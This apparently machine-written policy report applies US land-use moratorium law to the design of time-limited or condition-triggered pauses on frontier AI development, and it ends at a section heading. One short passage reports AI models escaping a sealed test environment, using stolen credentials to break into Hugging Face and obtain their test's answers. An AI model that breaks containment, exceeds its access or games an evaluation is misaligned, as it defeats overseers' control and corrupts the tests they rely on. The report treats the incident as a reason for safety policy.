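# Designing Time-Limited and Condition-Triggered Pauses on Frontier AI Development

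## What is an interim moratorium, and what kinds of AI pause have been proposed?

An interim moratorium is a temporary legal halt to an activity while a government studies it and writes lasting rules. Towns and counties in the United States use these moratoriums mostly for new building, and stop issuing permits for some months while they redraw the zoning. Since 2023, researchers, company executives and legislators have suggested similar halts to the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence. A pause is a halt to a defined part of that work. Pacing is a looser term for deliberately delaying when AI of a given capability appears, whether or not anything stops completely.

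Anyone drafting an AI pause can borrow a good deal from land-use law, but AI technology and the competition to develop it keep changing from the first day of a pause. A lakeshore lot under a two-year building freeze is the same lot when the freeze ends, and nobody in another country can build on it in the meantime. During an AI pause, researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, chipmakers keep producing faster chips, and developers beyond the government's reach keep working. Extending a town's freeze by a year to finish a study mostly costs landowners money, while extending an AI pause by a year also changes the technology and competition under study.

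### Why planners freeze building

Suppose a town decides to update its zoning. Surveys, drafting and public hearings will take a year or more, and people can roughly predict the new rules. An owner who would lose under them has good reason to apply for a permit now, because in many places the old rules will then protect the project. In Wisconsin, for instance, local officials must judge an application by the ordinances in force on the day they receive it, according to the Wisconsin Towns Association's *Exploring Local Moratoria in Wisconsin* (2020). Lawyers call this protection a vested right, and planners call the rush to get one the "race of diligence".

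Developers who rush to build before a new plan is finished undermine it by putting up buildings that the new rules would have forbidden, and those buildings generally stay up. Officials who see this coming may also rush out an ordinance without the studies or public comment it needs. A freeze on permits removes the reason for both developers and officials to hurry. Another reason for a moratorium, and the one closest to the situation with AI, is that a new kind of land use may arrive, such as a wind farm or a big-box store, that needs a place in the town's plans and laws. Local officials in New York give this reason in a guide that the Town of Harpersfield distributes.

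Courts have mostly accepted the reasoning. In *New Jersey Shore Builders Ass'n v. Tp. of Ocean* (1974), the builders argued that precedents on "interim zoning" did not cover a moratorium. The judges saw no legal difference, since both delay certain building until a new ordinance is ready. The leading national case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), about development freezes around Lake Tahoe. The summary of the case printed in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2002) calls moratoria "an essential tool of successful development". But the Wisconsin association warns that towns whose real aim is to stop one unpopular project will face other laws that protect owners.

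### The five parts of a moratorium

Lake Tahoe shows how such a measure works. The regional agency there had 12 months to write a new plan and realised it would miss the deadline. On 26 August 1983 it suspended project reviews, approvals and new permit applications "pending adoption of the new regional plan", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Tahoe-Sierra v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*. It adopted the plan on 26 April 1984, 32 months after it first halted most building on the highest-risk land.

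The *trigger* is the event, measurement or finding that puts a measure into force, which at Tahoe was a late plan. The *scope* is what must stop and what may continue. The *duration* is how long the halt lasts, though the 1983 Tahoe resolution set no end date. The *required work* is what the government is supposed to do during the halt, which at Tahoe was to write the plan. If the law makes that work a duty, it is a study mandate. The *exit condition* is the fact or decision that ends the halt, which at Tahoe was the plan's adoption. Wisconsin towns must now include most of these elements in the text of a development moratorium, along with the reason for its length.

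How a pause starts and how it ends are separate choices, and people who talk about a "conditional pause" often mean only one of them. A date-limited pause has a sunset clause, which ends it on a set day regardless of what has happened by then. A condition-triggered pause is enacted in advance but takes effect only after a specified event, such as a model showing dangerous abilities in a test. It might then last a fixed three months, or indefinitely. A pause that ends only on a condition runs until someone finishes the work or makes the required finding, as at Tahoe in 1983. Drafters can also combine these forms. A pause could begin on a trigger, last six months and allow one extension, or it could end when the work is done or on a backstop date, whichever comes first.

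The default rule, which sets what happens if nobody acts by the deadline, matters a great deal because it determines who can win by stalling. Opponents can if the pause lapses on a set date, and supporters can if it continues until a condition is met. The Tahoe plan came late, and the freeze continued. California sued the day the plan was adopted, arguing that it was too weak, and a federal court blocked the plan.

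### What an AI pause would stop

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings that no person chose individually. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the settings to improve its answers. This uses thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months. Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation those chips can do. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is now far behind the most capable models.

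Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). All such work aimed at more capable models is called capabilities R&D. Much of it happens between large training runs, so a rule that stops only those runs would let it continue.

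Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which in turn build theirs. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing a range from routine help with data-filtering code to a model that designs its successor with no human intervention or understanding. By May 2026, Anthropic was already partway along this range. Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged, though people were still better at choosing the goals.

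### The 2023 open letter

The best-known early proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. It drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large computing facilities, audits and liability rules.

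As a draft moratorium, the letter is strong on required work but weak in almost every other respect. It has no trigger beyond "now", and "at least" six months sets a minimum length but no maximum. It also has no measure of what counts as more powerful than GPT-4. Future of Life Institute staff addressed that only afterwards, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They wrote that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover runs above some threshold. They also admitted that the governance work on their list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so the minimum period would have ended with the work unfinished, and the letter had no default rule for that case.

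The six-month pause that the letter called for never happened. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported within days that Sundar Pichai would not commit to one. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute told its newsletter readers that a pause "never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists congressional hearings and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law as progress, but it also quotes one signatory, the psychologist Gary Marcus, complaining that "no new laws have passed". Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI. That effect is real, but the letter was only a petition, and the labs lost nothing by ignoring it.

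### Better-aimed pauses

Later in 2023 a group of forecasters and AI-risk researchers debated pausing online. All of them thought AI was dangerous, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month halt, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of the exchange. Companies probably needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the halt might not have slowed them down. Chips would keep improving during the halt, and everyone would start using them at once when it ended, turning gradual progress into a jump. This stored-up progress is usually called compute overhang. Town planners worry about a rush before a freeze, the "race of diligence", but AI regulators also have to worry about one afterwards.

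Another objection was that rivals would not stop. The institute had answered that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. That is a fair answer for a six-month pause, but it gets weaker with every extension.

Some participants preferred what the blogger calls a surgical pause, which is triggered by a condition and limited in length. It would start just before dangerous AI arrives, when safety researchers have the most advanced models to experiment on, and last a little less than the leading country's head start. Its weakness is that nobody may be able to tell when to start it or how long the head start is. Others wanted a regulatory pause, which would end only when a capable regulator was in place. Likewise, the ban on superintelligence that the same institute called for in 2025 would last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Matthew Barnett,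 one of the debaters, objected that halts of this kind tend to outlive their purpose, and cited the ban on above-ground nuclear tests as a temporary measure that became permanent.

### The return of the idea in 2026

The companies themselves revived the subject. Anthropic wrote in its June report that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Some commentators were skeptical. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) points out that the disasters feared in 2023 had not happened. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed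 to go public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before the report.

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company whose systems held the answers to their test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the breach as context for a statement that AI company employees published on 28 July.

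That statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,386. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories warned that automated AI research could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and a policy advocate who had spoken to many of them told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

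The 2026 statement is a request for the means to make a pause possible, above all a way to check that everyone has stopped, and it has none of the five parts. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) puts the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement.

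Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and studying them to learn about alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI's growing role in building its successors had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer, and the Hugging Face breach suggested that a more capable, equally misaligned group of AI agents could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. Today's models give researchers plenty to study, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

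In planners' terms, this is the claim that a moratorium is only as useful as the study it makes time for. It is a good objection to the half of the 2023 letter on technical safety, but a weaker one to the half on governance. A legislature did not need stronger models to set up a regulator, track large computing facilities or write liability rules, and a six-month head start on those tasks would have been of some use in 2026.

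Amodei's plan would also let training continue, so it is not a pause. Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the proposal. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it fearmongering. By November, in the follow-up essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He favoured laws that slow development, including a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next one.

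Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to reverse the order by pausing AI R&D as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. The pause would have no set end date. Development would resume, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. The two proposals differ because Amodei expects a great deal of progress on the required work in a year or two, while Lifland thinks it will take many years, far more than the American lead over China would cover.

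## Which rules keep land-use moratoria short and tied to planning?

The Tahoe building freeze may have had an end date, although the Justice Department's brief treats it as open-ended. Kahn, one of the Tahoe planning agency's lawyers, writes in *Lake Tahoe Clarity and Takings Jurisprudence* that the August 1983 suspension was for 90 days, and that the agency informally extended it when it expired on 26 November with no plan in place.

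State legislatures have written rules to prevent this. Towns and counties get most of their powers from their state, so legislators can limit how long a local moratorium lasts and specify what officials must prove and do to keep it in place. These rules differ widely across the seven states below.

| State | First term | Longest total | Required finding | Vote | Hearing | Study or work plan | Conditions for extension |
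|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 45 days | 2 years | Further approvals would cause a current, immediate threat to health, safety or welfare | Four-fifths, every time | Before each extension | A zoning proposal under study, or soon to be; written report 10 days before expiry | Same finding; much stronger proof for apartment projects |
| Washington | 6 months, or 1 year with a work plan | No cap | Findings of fact that justify the halt | No special vote | Within 60 days of adoption | Needed only for the 1-year term | New hearing and findings for each 6 months |
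| Minnesota (cities) | 1 year | 2½ years | None beyond protecting planning and public welfare | Majority of all members for housing | Beforehand for housing and livestock; before any extension | Study under way or authorised, or planning hearing held or scheduled | An outside approval or legally required process is late, or the city has no comprehensive plan |
| Oregon (shortage of public facilities) | Up to 60 days to adopt a correction program, then 6 months | About 2 years 2 months | New building would outrun water, sewers or similar facilities | No special vote | Before adoption, with 45 days' notice to the state | Correction program | Problem persists and officials are making reasonable progress; three extensions at most |
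| Oregon (compelling need, urban land) | 120 days | No cap | Existing law cannot prevent irrevocable public harm | No special vote | Same as above | Enough resources to finish the new rules in time | Same two tests; up to 6 months each |
| Maine | 180 days | No cap | Facilities shortage, or existing rules cannot prevent serious public harm | No special vote | Before a select board extends | None named | Problem persists and officials are making reasonable progress |
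| Utah | 180 days | 180 days | Compelling, countervailing public interest, or unregulated land | No special vote | No planning commission review needed | None in the general rule | None in the general rule |
| New Jersey | 6 months | 6 months | Clear imminent danger to health, in a health professional's written opinion | No special vote | None set | Halting development to prepare a plan is illegal | None |

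In all seven states the freeze ends if officials do nothing. The Tahoe agency's original default favoured builders even more. Kahn explains that under the agency's 1969 founding agreement, a project was approved automatically unless a majority of the board voted otherwise. He lists this rule first among the flaws that kept the agency from regulating effectively until Congress approved a new agreement in 1980.

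The states disagree most about whether planning is a good enough reason for a moratorium. Minnesota accepts it, but New Jersey legislators rejected it after judges there had accepted it in 1974. According to the law firm Archer, a 1975 New Jersey law still allowed interim zoning for a year, plus another year if the town showed good cause and diligence, but a 1985 amendment left only an exception for health dangers. In a 1989 case, summarised in Leagle's *N.J. Shore Builders v. Mayor*, a judge threw out a moratorium under that exception because the health officer's opinion lacked a factual basis. The court's opinion, in Justia's *NJ Shore Builders v. Mayor*, calls this a "strict necessity test" and contrasts it with the deference that judges usually give local lawmakers.

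Supporters of an AI pause justify it both by the need to write rules and by danger. If the pause rests on the need to write rules, the government mainly has to show that it is writing them. If it rests on danger, the government has to defend its evidence, and the companies that own the models will know more about them than the government's experts do.

Some courts also refuse to assume that a town has the power to impose a moratorium. In *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down a township's halt on development applications. The state's planning code let townships regulate development, but the court treated suspending development as a separate power that the code did not grant.

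### California's two-year calendar

California has the most detailed timetable, set out in section 65858 of its Government Code (current text on FindLaw). Suppose a city with a five-member council wants to freeze warehouse permits while it rewrites its zoning, and acts on 1 March 2027.

The council can adopt an urgency ordinance that day without the usual hearings, but it needs four of the five votes. The ordinance must include findings of a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and that approving more permits would cause that threat. It expires after 45 days, on 15 April. On 5 April, ten days before it expires, the council must issue a written report on what it has done about the problem.

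To extend the freeze, the council must give public notice, hold a hearing and again get four votes. The first extension can last 10 months and 15 days, to 1 March 2028, with another report due on 20 February 2028. After one more notice, hearing and four-fifths vote, the council can add a final year, to 1 March 2029, with a last report due on 19 February. The law allows no third extension. A council that gives notice and holds a hearing before the first 45 days begin can replace the two extensions with a single one of 22 months and 15 days, for the same two-year limit.

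The statute also bars a council from simply letting the freeze lapse and passing a new one. Any later interim ordinance covering the same property ends automatically when the first one does, and the council can begin a new freeze only in response to a different event or set of circumstances. Without these provisions, a council could avoid the two-year limit by passing a new freeze whenever it had the votes.

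At least one city has also lost in court over its findings. In September 2016 Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, froze new charter schools for 45 days, citing traffic among other concerns, and later extended the freeze by the 10 months and 15 days, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A state appeals court ruled against the city in 2019. The California Attorney General's *Urgency Ordinances and Ministerial Approval of Housing Projects* (2023) cites that case for the rule that an urgency ordinance without the required showings is invalid.

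The written report is a much weaker check. It must describe the measures taken, but the statute sets no minimum amount of progress, so a council could report that it had hired a consultant and then vote to extend. Ten days is also very little time for an outsider to read the report and object. The four-fifths vote is the main check, because any two members of a five-member council can end the freeze by voting against an extension.

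### Preventing endless renewal

California, Minnesota, Utah and New Jersey all cap the total length of a moratorium. The Maine Legislature's *§4356. Moratoria* instead lets a town renew a freeze for 180 days at a time, with no limit on renewals, but each time the town must find that the problem still exists and that it is making reasonable progress on it. The Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statute* applies the same two tests and also limits extensions to three when the freeze is due to a shortage of public facilities.

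The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 36.70A.390 Moratoria, interim zoning controls* (2023) is looser than any of these. A city can renew a moratorium for six months at a time, as often as it likes, if it holds a hearing and makes findings before each renewal. The findings don't have to mention progress.

In *Biggers v. City of Bainbridge Island* (2007), the Washington Supreme Court struck down a moratorium on shoreline development that the city had kept renewing for about three years. The vote was five to four, and the majority split on the reasons. Four justices thought the city had no authority to impose the moratorium. The fifth thought that cities can adopt reasonable moratoriums, but that this one had become unreasonable. The four dissenters also accepted that cities can adopt them, so five of the nine justices recognized that power even though the city lost.

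A bill from the Washington State Legislature (2009) would have allowed certain moratoriums to last six months only if officials wrote a detailed work plan for fixing the problem and made it public. The bill did not limit the number of renewals.

Courts can also set a deadline. In *Ecogen v. Town of Italy* (2006), a wind-power company challenged a New York town's freeze on wind projects, which had lasted about two years. The federal judge would not lift the freeze immediately, but ordered the town to finish its wind-power rules within 90 days or else decide the company's request for an exemption. This seems a sensible remedy for a late plan, because it gives the town time to finish but removes its reason to delay.

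Minnesota tightened its rule on extending moratoria. An older version of the statute let a city extend its one-year freeze for whatever periods it thought appropriate, up to 18 more months. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 258-S.F.No. 2274* (2004) placed limits on interim ordinances, and by the time of its *Minnesota Statutes 2005 Supplement* (2005), a city needed one of a few listed reasons for an extension.

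Those reasons remain in the current text, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 462. Planning, Zoning*. If a review that the law requires from a state, federal or metropolitan agency is running late, a city can extend its moratorium for up to 120 days after the review is finished. The same applies to any other process required by a statute or court order. A city with no comprehensive plan can extend for up to another year. Apart from a separate rule for land near airports, a city cannot extend merely because its own work is behind schedule. In Maine, by contrast, officials who are behind schedule can still extend if they can show some progress.

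### Making officials do the study

A moratorium with no study behind it is only a temporary ban, and how firmly the law guards against this depends on small differences in wording. A California city need only intend to study a zoning proposal "within a reasonable time". The Minnesota Legislature's *394.34 Interim Zoning* requires a county to intend to do so "in good faith", which a landowner can at least contest in court. A Minnesota city usually needs a study already under way or formally authorised, or a planning hearing held or scheduled.

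Washington instead gives cities an incentive to plan. Its moratoria normally last six months, but a city that develops a work plan for the related studies can have a year. MRSC's *Development Regulations and Zoning*, a guide for the state's local governments, describes the same rule. The incentive is fairly weak, though, because a city without a work plan can get a second six months by holding another hearing.

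Oregon has the strictest rules. A city that freezes building because it is short of water or sewers has 60 days to adopt a program to correct the shortage. Jacksonville stopped all new construction in the areas served by its water system on 18 September 1990, and then adopted such a program. Landowners challenged the program, but the state's Land Use Board of Appeals upheld it in May 1991 (Sherton, 1991).

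When an Oregon city justifies a moratorium by some other compelling need, it must determine in advance that it has enough resources to finish the new rules before the moratorium ends, and explain why other methods would not work. The 2023 open letter would have failed the first requirement, because its organisers expected the work to take longer than the pause.

When a Utah county halts building along a possible highway route, the halt lasts only while the route is being studied, according to a version of the county statute that FindLaw publishes. This rule would be easy to copy, but officials could keep a study going in name only, so it would work best alongside a deadline.

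Oregon also has a rule against undeclared moratoria. A local government that repeatedly delays or withholds permits must adopt either a formal moratorium, with all the required findings, or a public facilities strategy. Without this rule, a city could avoid the statute's limits by telling its staff to work slowly. An AI regulator could similarly impose an undeclared pause if developers needed a licence for each large training run and the agency delayed their applications.

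### Halts aimed at one applicant

Officials sometimes cite a need for planning only after an unpopular company applies for a permit, and Minnesota's courts have had to decide when that is acceptable. In *Medical Services v. City of Savage* (1992), the city imposed a moratorium after a company applied to build a facility for infectious medical waste. The state court of appeals held the moratorium invalid because a city may not use one arbitrarily to delay or prevent a single project.

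*Pawn America v. City of St. Louis Park* (2010) began similarly, when a pawnshop chain wanted to open a store, but the city won. The council had authorised a study of pawnshops before adopting the freeze, and the freeze applied to other pawnshops as well. The state supreme court did not object that one company's plans had prompted the study and the freeze. An application can alert officials to a real gap in their rules, but they must then study the gap and treat everyone it affects alike.

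Several statutes protect applicants more directly. In Minnesota, an interim ordinance generally cannot stop a subdivision that already has preliminary approval, and it cannot give officials more time to decide an application filed before the ordinance took effect. *Utah Code § 17-27a-504*, the county statute as it stood in 2024, limits the use of a temporary rule against a specific application. Utah has since renumbered these provisions, but Counsel Stack's *Utah § 17-79-504* shows that a county still must find a "compelling, countervailing public interest" unless the area is unregulated.

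This problem is harder with AI because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas a town may have dozens of landowners who could build a warehouse. If one AI company is well ahead, a pause on models above a certain level of ability will stop only that company, however general the wording. The Minnesota cases suggest that such a pause could still be valid if the study is real and the rule would apply equally to the next company to reach the threshold. The pause would look much less defensible if legislators set the threshold just below one company's unreleased model and did no study.

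### An AI pause clause built from these parts

A drafter could combine the better devices roughly as follows. The numbers are only illustrative.

- The pause has a first term of 90 days. It can start immediately, with a public hearing within 30 days.
- A work plan, published with the order, names each task, who must do it, the money and staff available, and a due date. One task might be to build a reliable test for a particular dangerous ability. Another might be to find a way of checking that a data center has stopped training.
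- Thirty days before the term ends, the responsible agency publishes a report on each task. An outside body reviews it.
- The first extension, of up to six months, needs a three-fifths vote and written findings that the danger remains and the work has advanced. Later extensions need two-thirds.
- The pause ends after two years in total, and nobody can restart it on the same grounds.

None of the seven states makes the vote harder with each extension. California requires four-fifths from the beginning, so starting a freeze is as hard as prolonging one. There is a good argument for a rising threshold for AI pauses, because the evidence will be thinnest at the start, when delaying a pause may be most dangerous, and after nine months the government should be able to persuade more people. But a pause could then end with the work nearly complete because a third of the members had lost patience.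 To help prevent this, an ordinary majority could grant a fixed number of extra days if an outside evaluation were late, as a short extension on Minnesota's model.

The drafter would also have to consider who caused a delay. Minnesota's rule works because the late party is usually another public agency with no stake in the outcome. During an AI pause, much of the study would depend on access to the companies' models, staff and computers, and a company that wanted the pause to lapse could be slow to provide it. The clause should therefore add time for any delay that a paused company causes, but not for delays caused by the government's own failure to hire staff.

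California sets a stricter test for extending a moratorium that blocks apartment buildings. The council must have substantial evidence of a specific, significant harm to health or safety, and must show that no feasible, less restrictive alternative would work as well. An AI pause could require similarly strong justification for extending any part that hinders safety research.

The supermajority votes are much harder to transfer to a federal AI pause. A California council cannot lower the four-fifths requirement, because the state legislature set it. Congress has no higher legislature to bind it, so if it passed a pause that required a two-thirds vote to extend, a later Congress could extend or abolish the pause with a new law passed by ordinary majority. The two-thirds rule would be binding only if Congress gave the decision on extensions to a commission, which could not rewrite the statute.

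### Can terms of months keep up with AI?

The events that revived the idea of an AI pause in 2026, from Anthropic's June report to Amodei's November essay, took place within roughly 180 days, the length of one moratorium term in Maine. A finding about which models are dangerous could easily be out of date before the first term of a pause ended.

Speed matters most at the start of a pause. Oregon requires 45 days' notice before the final hearing, which is considerate towards landowners but could give an AI developer time to finish a large training run, since one may take only weeks. California's emergency route fits AI far better, as does Washington's rule that officials may act first and hold the hearing within 60 days.

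Changing the scope of a pause partway through is also difficult. Suppose the pause covers training runs above a certain amount of computation, and after two months researchers find a way to get the same ability from half as much. The Oregon Court of Appeals held in 2008 that a city cannot amend a moratorium without repeating the full adoption procedure, according to the case notes in Public.Law's *ORS 197.520*. Under that rule, a new threshold would require another notice period and hearing, and by then it might need changing again. An AI statute would have to let an agency adjust the threshold quickly within limits set in advance, without letting it change the end date.

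Terms of about three months, with monthly technical updates, seem a reasonable compromise. If terms lasted only a few weeks, the people doing the study would spend much of their time defending it, and judges would rarely rule before a term ended. The city of Bandon, Oregon, adopted the first of four moratoriums on 5 December 1989, and it expired after 35 days. The Land Use Board of Appeals reversed it on 13 July 1990, six months after it had ended (Holstun, 1990). A series of 35-day AI pauses could escape effective review in the same way.

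The total length is harder to settle because it depends on how long the safety work will take. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked in *Tahoe-Sierra*, excerpted in *Chapter 23 Land Use Moratoria*, that any moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism". If Amodei's year or two is enough, California's two-year cap is about the right length. If the work takes many years, as Lifland expects, the cap would end the pause before the work was done, and only renewals without a fixed limit, as in Maine, would allow enough time. But in Maine the officials who want more time also decide whether they have made reasonable progress. An AI pause on that model would need someone else to check, as Oregon's board does, and they would have to understand the research well enough to judge its progress.

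## Why have some data center moratoria held up while others fell?

AI companies train and run their models in data centers, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. In 2026 many American towns and counties froze permits for new data centers, and some developers sued. Ohio had more than 100 of these moratoria, according to the Marietta Times article *Village with data center moratorium won’t have to consider site plan* (2026). Their lengths varied. Washington Township started with 90 days, while Waterville Township chose 12 months, according to the dataset *Ohio Moratoria*.

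These disputes are only indirect evidence about a halt to AI research, because the measures regulate buildings, power and water. A developer blocked in one county can build in another, and researchers can keep training models in existing data centers. A national freeze on construction, which some members of Congress have proposed in the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, would stop developers from moving to another county but would still allow training in existing data centers. Still, the disputes are recent, involve some of the same industry, and show which mistakes make a moratorium fail quickly.

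| Place | Measure and length | Challenge | Outcome by early December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial County, California | Emergency freeze from June 2026, at first through July | Court case | Judge struck it down; county is drafting a replacement | Too little evidence of a current and immediate threat |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Ban in November 2025; moratorium of up to 180 days from January 2026, plus a 180-day extension | Developer asked the state supreme court to order a review of its plans | Village won unanimously | Developer had not reached the permit application stage |
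| Nashville, Tennessee | Permit pause from 21 July to 1 December 2026, alongside permanent rules | Federal suit over vested rights, due process and equal protection | Judge dismissed most or all of the suit but let the developer refile; pause expired on schedule | Developer was inconsistent about what property right it had |
| Hill County, Texas | Up to 1 year, from May 2026 | $100 million federal suit | County repealed it in June | Doubtful legal power and the risk of damages |
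| Logan County, Illinois | 12 months, from May 2026 | Legal opinion from the state's attorney | County went back to considering the project | State's attorney declared it invalid |

### Imperial County's missing evidence

Imperial County is a rural area on California's border with Mexico. It approved a data center of about a million square feet, which would be the biggest in the state, and then local leaders turned against it (Brennan, 2026, *This rural, California county approved a massive new data center*). On 16 June 2026, the Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to freeze all data center projects through July (Suzuki, 2026, *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium*).

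Imperial County's vote to freeze data center development easily met California's four-fifths requirement, but a judge struck down the freeze in September because the county had not provided enough evidence of a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). The first 45-day term had run out before the ruling, so the county had presumably extended the freeze.

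The county wanted to give officials time to study the effects of large data centers. In Minnesota, a real study would have done much to justify the freeze. In California, the need for study did little to justify it, because needing time to study a project does not show that it is dangerous. Officials who say they don't yet know what a project will do also partly concede that they cannot prove an immediate threat.

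Supporters of an AI pause could easily end up in the same position, since one of their main arguments is that nobody knows what the next models will be able to do. If Congress copied California's test, the government would need more specific evidence, such as evaluation results from a particular model or a record of an incident like the Hugging Face breach. But it may be easier to show that harm is "immediate" for AI than for a data center. One that still needs permits and construction is unlikely to harm anyone this month, while a company can train a model in weeks and start using it internally straight away.

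The Imperial project lost its approval even though the freeze failed. Judge L. Brooks Anderholt overturned the approval in a separate ruling because county officials had illegally shielded the project from state environmental review, according to Suzuki (2026), in *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*. An ordinary law requiring review before construction therefore stopped the project when an emergency measure could not. Similarly, if a law required an outside safety review before every large AI training run, the government could delay a run without having to prove an emergency.

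The county says it is working on a new moratorium that addresses the judge's concerns. California's rule against restarting a moratorium on the same property might block it, although the county could argue that an ordinance the court threw out should not count as a first moratorium.

### Lordstown and the right to finish a project

Bristolville 25 Developer wants to build a $3.6 billion data center campus in Lordstown, Ohio, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Squabble Over Data Center in Lordstown Goes to Ohio Supreme Court*. Lordstown has 3,332 residents, so the campus would cost more than $1 million per resident.

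Bristolville bought industrial land for the campus in February 2025 and submitted a draft site plan on 20 October. The next day the village's zoning administrator replied that the council was already considering a ban on data centers, and that the office could not start its review until the council decided. The council passed the ban about two weeks later. The ban exempted existing data centers and those under construction, which did not help Bristolville. The company then asked the Ohio Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes officials carry out a legal duty.

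In January 2026, with the case under way, the village repealed the ban and adopted a moratorium of up to 180 days. This improved its position in court because it could now say, as it did in its formal answer, that the ban Bristolville was complaining about no longer existed. WFMJ's *Lordstown answers data center developer’s legal action in Ohio Supreme Court* describes that answer. In June the council extended the moratorium by another 180 days, to the end of the year.

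Bristolville argued that it had a vested right to a decision under the rules in force on 20 October, when the village still allowed data centers. Ohio law gives this argument some support. In *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960), the state supreme court held that an owner's right to a building permit is secure once the owner applies. An Ohio Court of Appeals stated the same rule for zoning permits in 2013. But *Gibson* protects an owner who "has complied with all the legislative requirements" for the permit, as quoted by another appeals court in *Zaremba Development Co. v. City of Fairview Park*.

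That condition decided the Lordstown case. Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026), a summary from the court's own news service, explains the village's procedure. A developer first shares its plans with the village engineer and other officials, who work through details such as utilities, stormwater and safety with the developer and send written comments. The developer then submits a final site plan to the planning and zoning commission, and can apply for a zoning permit only after the commission approves the plan. Bristolville had sent in a draft for the first step. On 20 October 2026, exactly a year later, the justices ruled unanimously that the village did not have to consider it. They added that the village might have had a duty to act if the company had finished the earlier steps and could apply for a permit.

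Bristolville also relied on a 1941 case in which a city council passed an emergency ordinance to stop a commercial building. The court ordered the city to issue the permit, partly because the council had not followed its own process for changing the zoning. The justices thought Bristolville had misapplied this case as well. The 1941 case still shows that a government can lose in court if it skips its own procedures to act quickly.

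The village clearly won in Lordstown, but the ruling was fairly narrow. It depended on how far the developer had got, and the justices did not rule on whether data centers would harm the village. An Ohio company that filed a complete permit application before a moratorium began would have a much better case.

The ruling also gives local governments a reason to put many steps before the permit application, since a developer still working through them has no vested right. WFMJ's *Lordstown* reports that the town's officials said they were "not refusing" to review the plan and that it had "numerous issues". That may well have been true, but officials who wanted to stall could say the same. Oregon's rule against undeclared moratoria would be a useful safeguard against such stalling.

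Another developer, K-Nova II, has asked the Ohio Supreme Court to make the village of Commercial Point vote on the company's site plan despite a longer, 18-month moratorium, according to Scioto Post's *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court*. K-Nova may have the same problem as Bristolville if Commercial Point also treats a site plan as a step before the permit application.

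### DC BLOX and due process

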